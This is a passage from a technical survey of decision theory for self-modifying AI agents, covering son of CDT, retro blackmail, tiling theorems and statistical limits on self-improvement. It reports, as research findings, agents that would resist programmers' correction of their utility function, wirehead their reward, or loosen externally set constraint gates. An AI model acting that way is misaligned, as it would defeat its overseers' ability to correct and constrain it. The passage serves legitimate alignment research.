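The difference between CDT and EDT may be smaller than the table suggests. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy, Demski argued that an EDT agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem only if Omega can predict the agent better than the agent can predict itself. Otherwise the agent already knows anything its act could reveal. By the same reasoning, if an EDT agent can predict its own rewrite as well as Omega can, it learns nothing new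 by carrying it out, and it refuses to do so when Omega has based its prediction on the old code. Demski also thought a CDT agent that learned about causes from experience might come to take one box against a perfect predictor, because no experiment would show that the prediction was independent of its choice.

### How many free parameters?

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats updateless CDT and updateless EDT as separate theories. Both take one box in two of its test problems, but in another, updateless EDT cooperates and updateless CDT defects. On this account, updateless theories can still disagree about whether an agent should count what its choice merely correlates with.

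Garrabrant has a different view of how deep that disagreement is. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, he said that the updateless versions of CDT and EDT differ only if the agents have odd, non-Bayesian beliefs, but that unfortunately all real agents have such beliefs. He also distinguished the choice between CDT and EDT and the choice of whether to update from a third question, whether the agent thinks of itself as a physical object or as an algorithm.

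This third question matters in the mugging. A CDT agent that thinks of itself as a physical object believes it can't affect the old prediction, but one that thinks of itself as an algorithm, as in functional decision theory, believes its decision also affects Omega's earlier calculation. The second agent's successor would pay if Omega based its prediction on the old code. So the "free parameter" in Garrabrant's argument includes what the original agent takes itself to be, as well as which traditional theory it uses.

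### The moment that son of CDT never gets past

According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the moment when the CDT agent writes its successor has "magical significance" for that successor. All later descendants use the same moment to decide which predictions they can influence.

To see why, suppose that at 1 p.m. son of CDT considers moving the dividing line from noon to 1 p.m. The new version would refuse an Omega that had read the code at 12:30, which forgoes $450 by the noon standard. Moving the line back to 11 a.m. would make it pay an Omega that had read the code at 11:30, which only loses money by the noon standard. So it leaves the line at noon.

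The clock time is only shorthand for whether the rewrite could have caused the prediction. If somebody predicts at midnight from a backup of the old code, son of CDT treats the prediction as if it had come before noon. It does the same if the predictor is too far away for any signal from the rewrite to have reached it.

A CDT agent has a motive to write this exception into its successor because, by CDT's calculation, the exception is worth $1,000 in Newcomb's problem and $50 in the mugging. A participant in one early online discussion had objected that the agent had no motive to include something so strange. The agent would leave the exception out if it gained more by doing so. If it expects one mugging with an old prediction, and a customer who inspects code will pay $60 for a program without the exception, leaving it out gains $10. "Son of CDT" therefore doesn't name one fixed program.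 The AI researcher Michael Cohen made this point in a 2018 exchange with Yudkowsky, arguing that the successor could be almost anything, depending on which adversaries the agent expected. Yudkowsky thought that CDT agents would mostly build the same thing.

Soares and Fallenstein show that the exception can be expensive, using a problem they call retro blackmail. It is a variation on their story about the stock-trading AI and the researcher with a virus. The researcher now has the AI's *original* code, and the AI can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to use the virus. The AI would do best to become an agent that refuses blackmail. The researcher would foresee this rewrite from the original code and would not use the virus.

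A CDT agent doesn't make the change, because it believes that nothing it does now can affect the researcher's study of its old code. If that study predicts payment, the virus will arrive anyway, and a successor that refuses will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein say that an agent certain that the researcher expects payment would even pay up to $49 million to avoid the change. Rewriting itself before the theft doesn't help either, as long as the thief gets the original code. The agent could protect itself by causal means, such as deleting every old backup, but not by resolving to refuse.

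Yudkowsky gave Cohen a similar example based on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. An agent using a logical decision theory, Yudkowsky's name for the family that includes UDT and FDT, might reject every offer below $9.99. If it chose this policy by studying the CDT agent's original code, the CDT agent regards the threat as fixed and builds a successor that offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. Cohen asked how the other player could tell who counted as a successor. Some human has presumably followed CDT, so perhaps every AI would count as one. Another participant, Linda Linsefors, pointed out that the successor could hide its origins. These objections limit the exploit to opponents who know a good deal about the ancestor, but an AI whose early versions are in other people's hands could still be exploited.

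### What has to happen before noon

The argument assumes that the agent rewrites itself early enough. If it computes a digit before rewriting itself, its successor will refuse to pay on that digit. Timing also matters for other evidence. An EDT agent that rewrites itself before the letter about termites arrives builds a successor that refuses to pay, but if it waits until it has read the letter, it builds one that pays. Soares and Fallenstein remark that EDT is unstable under self-modification for reasons similar to CDT's.

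But an agent that rewrites itself very early has to judge programs when its beliefs are worst. Dai raised this problem in reply to Garrabrant, and also worried that rival builders would give their AIs too little time to think in order to commit first. Garrabrant answered that he planned to leave the amount of early thinking adjustable and prove that an agent with enough of it does well on sufficiently distant problems. He regarded this as a way to study what a solution would achieve, not as a solution itself.

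The agent must also have enough reason to rewrite itself. If it gives the mugging on a distant digit a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever happening, a program that pays is worth 4.5 cents more than one that refuses. Changing the code would be a mistake if it cost more than that, including the risk of a bug.

When the agent rewrites itself, it can adopt a single rule that covers games it never thought about. Soares and Fallenstein describe a CDT agent's ideal successor as one that always takes whatever action would have been best by the causal reasoning available at the time of the rewrite. Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) calls a similar idea "generalized precommitment", committing now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

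However, the successor then has to work out what its ancestor would have wanted, and the ancestor may have had no opinion. Soto compares this to planning a move in a board game and then discovering that the rules forbid it, so the plan no longer tells you what to do. The successor can fill in what its ancestor would have decided in various ways, but Soto suspects that the ones most people would find sensible implicitly use things learned since, which makes the successor partly updateful.

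Finally, the rewrite has to last. If the agent only adds an instruction to pay and otherwise keeps using CDT, its successor will compute that the digit is even and delete the instruction to save $100. Omega would foresee this and withhold the prize. The agent therefore has to replace the decision procedure that would lead to the deletion with one under which it would not switch back.

One commenter on Garrabrant's argument wanted the agent to hand over only to another limited agent, which could ask a powerful oracle about the effects of different policies. The commenter feared that without such a restriction, agents could settle into blackmail that hurt all of them and that none would abandon. Dai doubted the restriction would achieve much, since a successor that can act in the world can build some other agent and give it all its resources.

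### If you trust the parent, should you trust the child?

Garrabrant himself found son of X unsatisfying. You may understand X well and still have little idea what X would build, so you can't reason directly about how the successor will behave. There is also usually no philosophical reason to want son of X in particular, and he thought that if there were, somebody would have given it its own name.

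A commenter replied that this makes son of X unpleasant to think about but doesn't make X dangerous to build. If we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we are in trouble whether or not it replaces itself. The commenter accepted that a poor decision theory would do some harm in the short run, but thought other problems, such as getting an AI to learn what its builders intend from limited data, were much more urgent and likely to be fatal if nobody solved them. The commenter also saw a reasonable chance that a better understanding of AIs built for bounded tasks would make the question obsolete.

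Soares and Fallenstein had considered the same suggestion, that programmers could leave the system to work out its own decision theory, and rejected it because of retro blackmail. The commenter is right that the rewrite creates no new fault, since the successor's refusal to commit against old predictions comes directly from CDT. But the rewrite makes that fault permanent. Someone who trusts CDT only because they expect a clever agent to outgrow it is relying on an improvement that a CDT agent would choose not to make. Yudkowsky concluded that decision theory has several stable endpoints, and that CDT leads to son of CDT instead of FDT.

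Another commenter thought the whole approach mistaken because UDT uses one mechanism for two problems, coordinating different instances of an agent and keeping the agent caring about possibilities that its observations have ruled out. UDT coordinates instances by relying on them to reason in the same way, much as two identical programs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. But real instances have different amounts of computing power and may be working on unrelated tasks. The commenter proposed that instances should share a fixed definition of their values, use whatever decision algorithms suit them, and coordinate as unrelated agents would.

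In the mugging, an agent of this kind would pay after computing the digit because it would still care about what happened in the case where the digit was odd. It would not need an earlier self to bind it to paying. Son of CDT lacks such values because it disregards any possibility outside the causal future of its rewrite. The proposal also doesn't limit how much the agent may think, because thinking would change its beliefs but not what it cared about.

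It is hard to say what the values are. They would have to make sense to agents in worlds with different physical laws, including agents who don't know the laws of their own world, and still assign value to all the other worlds. The commenter thought each requirement was fairly easy to meet alone, but was "utterly confused" about how to meet them together. The other half of the proposal is cooperation between unrelated agents. The commenter wrote that we know this is possible in great generality, while Dai thought only that it might be. A digit of pi adds a further problem. If the digit is even, the case in which it is odd is a contradiction rather than another place in the universe, and nobody has explained how to value what happens in a contradiction.

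### A weak agent directing a stronger one

In 2017, Garrabrant located the difficulty in the third step of his earlier argument, where the weaker agent chooses what the stronger one will run. In the models where updatelessness is well understood, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and only has to observe the world. Because it is already as capable as it will ever be, it can write down a complete policy that its later selves can follow without thinking.

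An agent that is still learning mathematics can't always check what a policy leads to. In Garrabrant's coin example, the policy is "pay on heads", and the agent can work out its consequences. In his example with hard computations, the agent has to hand control to a complicated program whose reasoning it can't follow. Both agents are updateless in form, but the second commits to a policy without knowing what it has agreed to.

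He classed logical updatelessness as a problem of "robust delegation", his term for how a limited agent can get a more powerful agent to do its bidding. The limited agent starts out in control because it designs the other, but it may find it hard to keep that control. In most applications the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI. Robust delegation also includes value learning, in which a machine has to work out what people want, and corrigibility, in which a machine lets people correct it.

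As in the original argument, the agent picks its successor, but it has to pick from programs it can't run, using estimates that may be badly wrong. Like an agent using policy selection, it will tend to pick a program it has overrated, and if its rewrite is as binding as the argument requires, it can't reverse the mistake when it finds out.

Garrabrant thought that an agent could be reflectively stable only if its past and future selves always wanted the same things, and that this required a single center of control throughout its life. The center must be simple enough for the agent to follow while it is weak, and the agent must keep following it once it is strong. Demski and colleagues later sketched proofs that certain kinds of updateless agents have no reason to rewrite themselves, but Garrabrant's 2016 argument contains no such proof.

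### The case for son of EDT

Cole Wyeth argued in 2025 that son of EDT might be good enough. Wyeth objected to UDT because it can tie an agent forever to early mistakes, including mathematical ones. An EDT agent that chooses among whole policies using everything it knows at the time avoids going back to its earliest beliefs. It should do well in any Newcomb-like problem it anticipated, and Wyeth saw no way it would act much less reasonably than UDT, except in situations connected with its own creation.

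In the muggings on digits of pi, Son of EDT pays only if it hadn't computed the digit when it committed. Wyeth considers it reasonable to ask an agent to succeed only in problems it could see coming, which excludes muggings on digits it already knew. Someone who wants the agent to have been updateless all along will count each refusal as an expected loss of $450, judged from before the agent computed the digit.

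Wyeth conceded that son of EDT could inherit UDT's main fault. If it can rewrite itself without restriction, it may do so as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing. He hoped that it would need to do a lot of mathematics before it could conclude that a rewrite was worthwhile, by which time its beliefs would be better. It could also use what it had learned by then in each later rewrite. Whether this happens depends on the agent's design. Wyeth advised against letting a new agent modify itself unless its builders can undo the changes and restart it.

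EDT doesn't tile, so the agent might also rewrite itself in increasingly obscure ways until it has a policy that nobody can understand. Wyeth suspected that one could still analyze its behavior on the problems that matter. He also gave a more general reason for taking son of EDT seriously. Decision theorists use everything they know about agents to choose a policy for an agent they might build. If they reason as Bayesians, they are making the same kind of choice as an EDT agent designing its successor, so it isn't clear that they can find a better policy.

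### Agents made of heuristics

All of this assumes that the original agent has a decision theory X, which it uses to decide what to become. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski asked whether realistic agents even have a prior, or only a sequence of partly coherent states of belief. Soto similarly doubts whether they have an X.

Soto accepts that an ideal agent, one that assigns probabilities and maximizes expected value, will want a successor identical to itself only if it is completely updateless. This means it decides by its current prior and keeps that prior forever. But he describes real agents as collections of heuristics favored by some selection process, and he thinks such a process is very unlikely to produce complete updatelessness. Partial versions do emerge. His example is the human desire for retribution, which leads people to punish someone after the harm is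 done, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

Soto makes the same point about superintelligent agents with vague opinions about the future. If such an agent held a precise probability for every possible event, maximizing expected value might lead it to rewrite itself drastically, perhaps because it thought somebody running simulations would reward the change. Soto argues that abstract concepts work because they are loose and overlapping, and that an agent that thinks with them won't have the complete set of probabilities needed to justify the rewrite. He offers no experiment or proof for this conjecture about how minds work, but it suggests that Garrabrant's argument could fail for a real system before the first step.

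Soto expects real agents to resemble what he calls slow-learning policy selection. As in Demski's method, a small part of the agent recommends policies and a large part carries them out, but here the small part keeps learning too. Suppose the small part thinks at a thousandth of the large part's speed, and the large part needs 500 days to compute a certain digit of pi. The large part learns the digit on day 500, but the small part doesn't learn it until day 500,000. The agent pays Omega's $100 whenever the digit comes up before day 500,000, and refuses after that.

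## Theorems on when an agent has no reason to rewrite itself

A tiling theorem is needed to show that an agent would not modify itself once it had become updateless. Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The other agent is usually its own later self. A property tiles if agents that have it trust their later selves, and so have no motive to remove it. Whether an agent trusts a successor depends on which modifications the agent could make, so each theorem has to state which modifications it covers.

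### An agent that acts only on proofs

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that take an action only after proving from their axioms that it is safe. Suppose such an agent can build a faster successor that uses the same rule and axioms. The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it doesn't know what they will be. It needs a general argument that the successor will act only on a proof that its action is safe, that everything the axioms prove is true, and that the action will therefore be safe.

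The agent can't justify the middle step. It would have to prove, for actions it has never examined, that "if the axioms prove this action safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, consistent axioms prove such a statement only if they prove outright that the action is safe. So the agent can trust its successor only with actions it could have approved itself, a limit called the Löbian obstacle. Löb's theorem is also behind the agents' errors in the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge.

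The agent could instead approve a successor with weaker axioms, because a strong system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor can only approve one that is weaker still. If the first agent's axioms are 100 such steps above ordinary arithmetic, the sequence of successors ends after 100 rewrites.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) sets out what Löb's theorem depends on. Suppose the axioms prove "if φ is provable, then φ". Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then φ".

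1. Suppose L is provable. Then the axioms prove what L states, which is "if L is provable, then φ".
2. The axioms also prove that L is provable, because they are strong enough to verify their own proofs. Putting the two together, they prove φ.
3. So if L is provable, φ is provable, and by the opening supposition φ is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 amount to a proof of "if L is provable, then φ". But that is L, so L is provable, and by step 2 so is φ.

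The same argument works with "believed" in place of "provable". The agent must be able to think about sentences like L, believe whatever follows from its beliefs, believe that it has those beliefs, and believe every theorem of its logic. Ahrenbach points out that the standard logics of knowledge and belief assume all of these conditions except the first, and that humans and advanced AI would meet the first. Adding L to the language then makes both logics inconsistent. The usual logic of knowledge assumes that whatever an agent knows is true, but now implies that the agent knows every statement, true or false. The usual logic of belief assumes that the agent never believes a contradiction, but now implies that it believes one.

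Ahrenbach proposes two relaxed systems, "Reasonable" and "Supported" Löb-safe logic, that avoid this collapse. An agent needs a consistent way to reason about its own beliefs before it can trust a successor, but having one doesn't show that the agent would trust its successor.

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) suggests a way around the obstacle: the agent proves that its successor will have safety proofs, rather than proving directly that the successor will be safe. This is easy to prove if the successor acts only on such proofs. Someone must still trust the axioms to conclude that the successor will be safe, but that could be the designer rather than the agent.

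Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that maximizes expected utility only needs to expect that its successor will do at least as well as the alternatives, not to prove that the successor never errs. Armstrong didn't turn this into a tiling theorem. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) said he had lost interest in the proof-based approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and required solutions that looked less suspicious.

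### Policies that contain rewrites

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues take up Armstrong's suggestion for updateless agents. They call their results mathematical sketches, and they knew of no earlier published tiling theorem for updateless decision theory.

In the model, some actions are self-modifying. Each of these forces the agent to respond in particular ways to particular other observations, whatever its policy specified before. Every self-modifying action also has an imitation that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged. For example, a robot that can change its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to change them.

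Suppose the robot can solder in the morning, which will make it press a green button in the evening. Its policy says to solder, and would otherwise have had it press red:

| Observation | Policy | Effective policy |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Solder in "press green this evening" | Pretend to solder |
| Evening | Press red | Press green |

The effective policy produces the same outward behavior without any rewriting. To find it, one replaces each self-modifying action with its imitation, writes the forced responses into the policy, and repeats until no self-modifying actions are left. Demski and colleagues assume this process always ends in a single answer, which rules out rewrites that undo each other in a loop. They also assume every rewrite is certain to work.

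The theorems need a further assumption because an environment could penalize agents for not rewriting themselves. Demski and colleagues, following Yudkowsky, call a problem fair if success depends on how rationally an agent chooses and not on its other features. Penalizing agents that walk east is fair, since an agent can walk somewhere else, but penalizing agents whose programmers used C++ is not. Their formal version, policy fairness, requires that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility.

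This assumption excludes many ordinary reasons for a rewrite. If soldering made the robot think faster, or if someone paid it a cent to solder, soldering would be better than pretending, and the assumption would fail. The theorems therefore concern only whether an agent would rewrite itself to act differently.

### The proof for UDT 1.1

UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy π with the highest E[*u* | π∗ = π]. Write eff(π) for the effective policy of π. The theorem is that under policy fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. The complete proof is short:

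1. Take any policy π that contains a self-modifying action.
2. eff(π) contains none, so finding its effective policy changes nothing: eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
3. π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective policy. By policy fairness, E[*u* | π∗ = π] = E[*u* | π∗ = eff(π)].
4. So for every policy that involves rewriting there is one without it that scores exactly as well, and no self-modifying policy can beat all the others.

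If pressing green in the evening is worth $10, the robot gets $10 whether it solders or plans to press green, so it gains nothing by soldering. Fairness alone doesn't guarantee this. Newcomb's problem is fair, since the predictor pays according to what the agent will do, but a CDT agent still rewrites itself beforehand. UDT 1.1 has no reason to rewrite itself because it already counts the effect of its policy on predictions.

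"Never strictly prefers" allows ties, and the proof produces a tie for every self-modifying policy. In Yudkowsky's terms, the theorem shows that UDT 1.1 is reflectively consistent but not that it is reflectively stable. If the agent's prior assigns zero probability to an observation, and its response to that observation affects nothing elsewhere, then a rewrite that makes the response absurd doesn't lower expected utility under the prior. The agent might therefore carry out the rewrite, and it would behave absurdly if the prior was wrong and the observation occurred.

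### Trusting someone you can't predict

Demski and colleagues were dissatisfied with this theorem for another reason. UDT 1.1 makes all its decisions in one calculation, so the morning robot knows exactly what the evening robot will do and doesn't have to trust it.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had proposed a requirement that rules out such easy cases. Under the Vingean principle, a tiling result must allow for a trustor that can't predict exactly what the trustee will do. A chess player who hires a stronger player to take over a game is in this position. The first player can't predict the substitute's moves, since otherwise he could play as well himself, but he can still expect to win because he knows the substitute is strong and wants to win. An agent that expects to become smarter has to reason about its later self in the same way.

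Earlier work on Bayesian agents had also violated the principle. Such an agent must be able to represent itself before it can trust itself. Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein made this possible with "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that let a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. Demski objects that an agent with such an oracle can see its successor's actions in detail, so theorems that rely on these oracles have little bearing on agents that can't.

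UDT 1.0 is a better test because the agent remains unsure about the rest of its policy. But any theorem about it has to assume that coordination failures, such as pressing the red button twice, don't occur.

Demski and colleagues first do this with an assumption they call policy coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of its responses, judged separately, must also be at least as good as the agent's own response. Under this assumption and policy fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action:

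1. Suppose that on some observation it did. Then its own policy π∗ contains a self-modifying action there.
2. By policy fairness, eff(π∗) is exactly as good as π∗ overall.
3. By policy coordination, the response that eff(π∗) gives to this observation is therefore at least as good as the agent's own.
4. But that response is not self-modifying, which contradicts the supposition.

Here the agent doesn't have to know its later actions, but the proof doesn't show how it could come to trust them. Demski and colleagues write that the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

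### Trusting a procedure

In the paper's strongest theorem, the agent reasons about how its later self decides. The theorem covers only rewrites that fix the response to exactly one other observation and don't install further rewrites. For the robot, the proof compares soldering in "press green" with the best morning action that involves no rewriting.

1. *Fairness, action by action.* Soldering is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder, on the supposition that the evening robot will press green anyway.
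2. That is at most *M*, the value of the best possible pair of a harmless morning action and an evening action.
3. *Faith in the best pair.* The robot need not know which evening action belongs to the best pair. But it must expect at least *M* if it makes the best harmless choice now and its evening self takes "whichever action belongs to the best pair".
4. *Coordination.* The robot is certain that this evening action is the one UDT 1.0 would choose in the evening by itself.
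5. *Knowledge of the procedure.* The robot is certain that its evening self will use UDT 1.0. Supposing that it does so therefore adds nothing, and the best harmless morning action is worth at least *M* without any supposition about the evening.

Soldering is worth at most *M*, so the robot does not strictly prefer it. As the Vingean principle requires, the robot knows only that its evening self will do whatever UDT 1.0 recommends, and never predicts that that self will press green.

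The third step depends on a strong assumption, that the robot values its later choice as highly as if it already knew what the choice would be. Suppose green is the right button and is worth $10, red is worth nothing, and the morning robot is only 95% sure its evening calculation will come out as green. Without the assumption, leaving its evening self alone is worth $9.50 and soldering is worth $10, so it solders. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

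The steps also require the robot to have expectations about its own expectations. In 2013, Christiano and others devised a framework in which probabilities can refer to themselves without contradiction, but no real computer could carry out its calculations.

Demski and colleagues think the theorem could cover many more kinds of rewrite, but not all. An agent can observe the results of a small, temporary change and learn whether it worked out well, but it can't do this for a change that alters its behavior forever, because at any given time it has seen only part of what the change does. Locking in a policy after very little thought is risky for the same reason.

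### From perfect knowledge to learning

The robot's doubt about its own calculation is a form of logical uncertainty, so a realistic tiling theorem has to deal with the same problem that updateless decision theory already had with mathematics. Sam Eisenstat proved that, under certain conditions, an agent based on logical induction eventually learns to trust its own sequence of actions over any efficiently computable alternative that lasts a fixed number of steps. That agent is not updateless, however, and Soto and Demski's 2023 work on a logically updateless agent did not lead to a tiling theorem.

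*Understanding Trust* ends with a conjecture about how to get one. An agent that learns by thinking can't summarize what it knows as a list of observations, so its policy would assign an action to each complete state of belief. In a logical inductor, that state is the list of all current prices, and a sentence stating it is longer than any sentence that already has a price. The inductor would therefore need sensible beliefs about sentences far too long for it to have considered.

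Eisenstat's Bayesian version of logical induction supplies some of the rules for this. Demski and colleagues suggest adding two more. The first is that the expected value of A + B should equal the expected value of A plus the expected value of B. The second is that an agent that believes something about every number should believe it about each particular number, even when the resulting sentence is very long. They conjecture that some version of these rules would be enough for UDT 1.0 to tile.

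Demski continued this work in *Communication & Trust* (September 2025). According to Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), the paper began when Garrabrant suggested improving the theorems by letting instances of UDT communicate. In the first paper, self-modifying actions form a separate class and always succeed. In the second, any action can disrupt the agent's computation with some probability, just as a robot walking down a staircase might fall and damage its processor. Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) calls the second paper an incremental improvement.

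*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up, addresses the step that required too much. It proves that if the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, its preference for a rewrite is also at most ε. For example, the robot that expected $9.50 instead of $10 prefers soldering by at most 50 cents. The follow-up then considers an agent that faces the same choices repeatedly and learns their payoffs. If the agent keeps trying every combination of actions, but less and less often, its average preference for rewriting itself falls to zero.

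The agent can do this without making an irreversible rewrite. By the fairness assumption, it can learn what soldering is worth by pretending to solder in the morning and pressing green in the evening. If it doesn't explore, the proof needs further assumptions about how its choices in different situations depend on each other.

This is real progress on logical uncertainty, but the guarantee holds only on average. An agent could satisfy it and still strongly prefer a rewrite on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single permanent rewrite on one of those days could end its good behavior. The theorem also still covers only rewrites that change one response. It assumes that the successor keeps its predecessor's inductor, which an agent that rebuilt itself might well replace. And an agent that faces a choice only once can't learn by repeating it. MATS's page *Abram Demski*, which describes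 his research stream at the training program, still lists "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another.

### Perfect agents that keep their goals

A separate line of research starts from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a percept from its environment, and tries to collect as much utility as possible over time. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that chooses, at each step, both an action in the world and the policy it will use at the next step. In another version, the agent chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy. Each step yields between 0 and 1 units of utility, and the agent multiplies utility that comes *k* steps later by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Its total discounted utility is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if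 γ is 0.9.

Whether the agent misuses its freedom depends on how it evaluates the future:

| Agent | Whose actions it expects later | Utility function it judges them by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its current policy's | The one it will have then | It gives itself a utility function that is always 1 |
| Ignorant | Its current policy's | The one it has now | It is indifferent to rewrites and may damage itself |
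| Realistic | Those of the policy it will have then | The one it has now | It makes only harmless rewrites |

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that submits its moves as text and discovers a bug that lets it change its utility function by submitting a command. A hedonistic program sets its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board, and then has no reason to play well. A realistic program predicts that its later self would play badly after that change, which is worse by its current utility function, so it doesn't use the bug.

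The main theorem states that a realistic agent that starts out optimal loses nothing by being able to rewrite itself. Let π₁ be its first policy and π*ₜ* the one it has given itself by step *t*. Then after any history *h* that it actually reaches,

Q₁(*h*, π*ₜ*(*h*)) = Q₁(*h*, π₁(*h*))

where Q₁ is the expected future utility of an action by the agent's original standards. The proof goes step by step. If the next policy would act badly after some percept, choosing it would lower the agent's expected utility now, so an optimal agent won't choose it. The policy it does choose is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to that policy's choice of successor.

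This result handles ties better than the theorem for UDT 1.1, because Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent assigns every percept a nonzero probability. A rewrite that would make the agent act badly after even a very unlikely percept lowers its expected utility, so only harmless rewrites can tie for best.

The theorem of Everitt and colleagues covers less in another respect, because it assumes that percepts never depend on how the agent has modified itself. A predictor that reads the agent's new code and fills a box accordingly breaks this assumption, so the theorem doesn't contradict the finding that a CDT agent would rewrite itself before Newcomb's problem. Policy fairness, by contrast, lets other agents respond to how the agent would behave.

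Everitt and colleagues also list cases in which the agent's stability is unwelcome. The agent would resist programmers who tried to correct a mistake in its utility function. It might also remove its own tendency to explore, because trying actions that seem worse usually lowers expected utility. That is a problem for *Tiling Without Omniscience*, whose strongest result requires the agent to stay committed to exploring.

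### Small errors that grow

The theorem for realistic agents assumes that the agent always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but lets the agent make mistakes. Its ε-optimizer chooses actions whose expected future utility is at most ε below the best available.

If the agent is an ε-optimizer at the start and can rewrite itself, then by step *t* its expected loss can be as large as

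min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. A loss of δ at step *t* counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start. An agent that tolerates a mistake of size ε can therefore adopt a successor that will behave terribly far enough in the future. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent whose loss comes within a factor of γ of this bound, so the bound is nearly exact for the worst case.

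They find that other kinds of imperfection don't have this effect. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong beliefs, but which optimizes perfectly, makes no rewrite that looks bad to it, so its largest possible loss stays the same over time:

| Imperfection | Largest loss | With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε below the best | min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, about 1 at step 45, all 10 from step 67 |
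| Utility function wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at every step |
| Beliefs wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 at every step |

More patient agents deteriorate more slowly. With the same ε and γ = 0.99, the worst case reaches total loss after 918 steps.

The agent never gave up more than ε of the value it saw at the start, so it has lost little by its own discounted standard. The result matters to people who care about the distant future as much as the present and gave the agent a discount factor only to make its calculations manageable. It is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that typical agents would decline this fast. Their model also has no human operators who could correct the agent.

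*Tiling Without Omniscience* proves that a small error in valuing a later choice gives an agent only a small reason to rewrite itself. But Tětek and colleagues show that even when the reason is small by the agent's present standards, the rewrite can do great harm later if those standards give little weight to what happens then.

### Agents that outgrow their data

An agent may also rewrite itself to learn better and end up unable to learn reliably. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a program that learns to classify examples and can change the set of rules it chooses from. The paper's condition for reliable learning uses the set's VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way.

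Suppose an agent sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. With polynomials of degree up to *d*, the VC dimension is *d* + 1. Raising the degree by one never makes the best fit to the existing data worse and often makes it better, so an agent rewarded for fit may keep raising it. With 20 data points, an agent at degree 19 can fit them perfectly even if their labels were assigned at random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify new points correctly.

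Wang and colleagues ask when an agent is guaranteed to learn, meaning that a fixed number of examples is enough to get close to the best available rule with high probability, whatever the source of the data. They combine all the sets of rules the agent could adopt under its own procedure for approving changes. Such learning is possible if and only if this combined set has a finite VC dimension. If there are infinitely many sets, the combined set can have an infinite VC dimension even when each set's VC dimension is finite.

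They propose a "Two-Gate" rule that keeps an agent within this boundary. It accepts a change only if both of these hold:

- The new rule's error on separate validation data is lower by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for chance variation in that data and τ is a chosen margin.
- The new set of rules lies inside a larger set, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most *K*.

With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. If the agent starts with an error of 30%, the best rule in the larger set has an error of 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can make at most ten changes. The final rule's error exceeds that of the best rule in its own set by at most roughly √((*K* + log(1/δ))/*m*), ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, where *m* is the number of training examples and δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. A larger *K*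 therefore requires more data to keep the same bound.

This limit applies to guarantees that hold for every source of data, and large neural networks often learn well without such a guarantee. The proofs also assume that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, which is rarely true for an agent acting in the world. But the result shows that an agent could keep the same goal, use its original utility function to approve every change to itself, and still lose any assurance that it can learn what it needs to pursue that goal.

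An agent that can rewrite itself might also rewrite the gates in the Two-Gate rule. If a looser cap would let the agent fit its data better, loosening it may score higher under the agent's utility function. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates impossible to change, enforcing them from outside, or accepting changes to them only if the cap survives, but they don't claim to have solved the problem. An agent that controls its own gates would need a tiling theorem for them.

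## Acting on a mistaken prior, and how a prior might be revised

The tiling theorems for updateless agents judge every rewrite by the agent's prior. If the prior is wrong, an agent that satisfies them can repeat the same mistake forever and see no reason to change itself. Suppose an agent is certain that every coin Omega tosses is an independent fair toss, so it expects to gain $450 a game by paying. In fact, the coins land heads 99% of the time, and heads is the side on which Omega asks for money. Paying is then worth

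0.01 × $1,000 − 0.99 × $100 = −$89

a game. After 1,000 games the agent has lost about $89,000 instead of gaining the $450,000 it expected, and it pays again the next time it sees heads.

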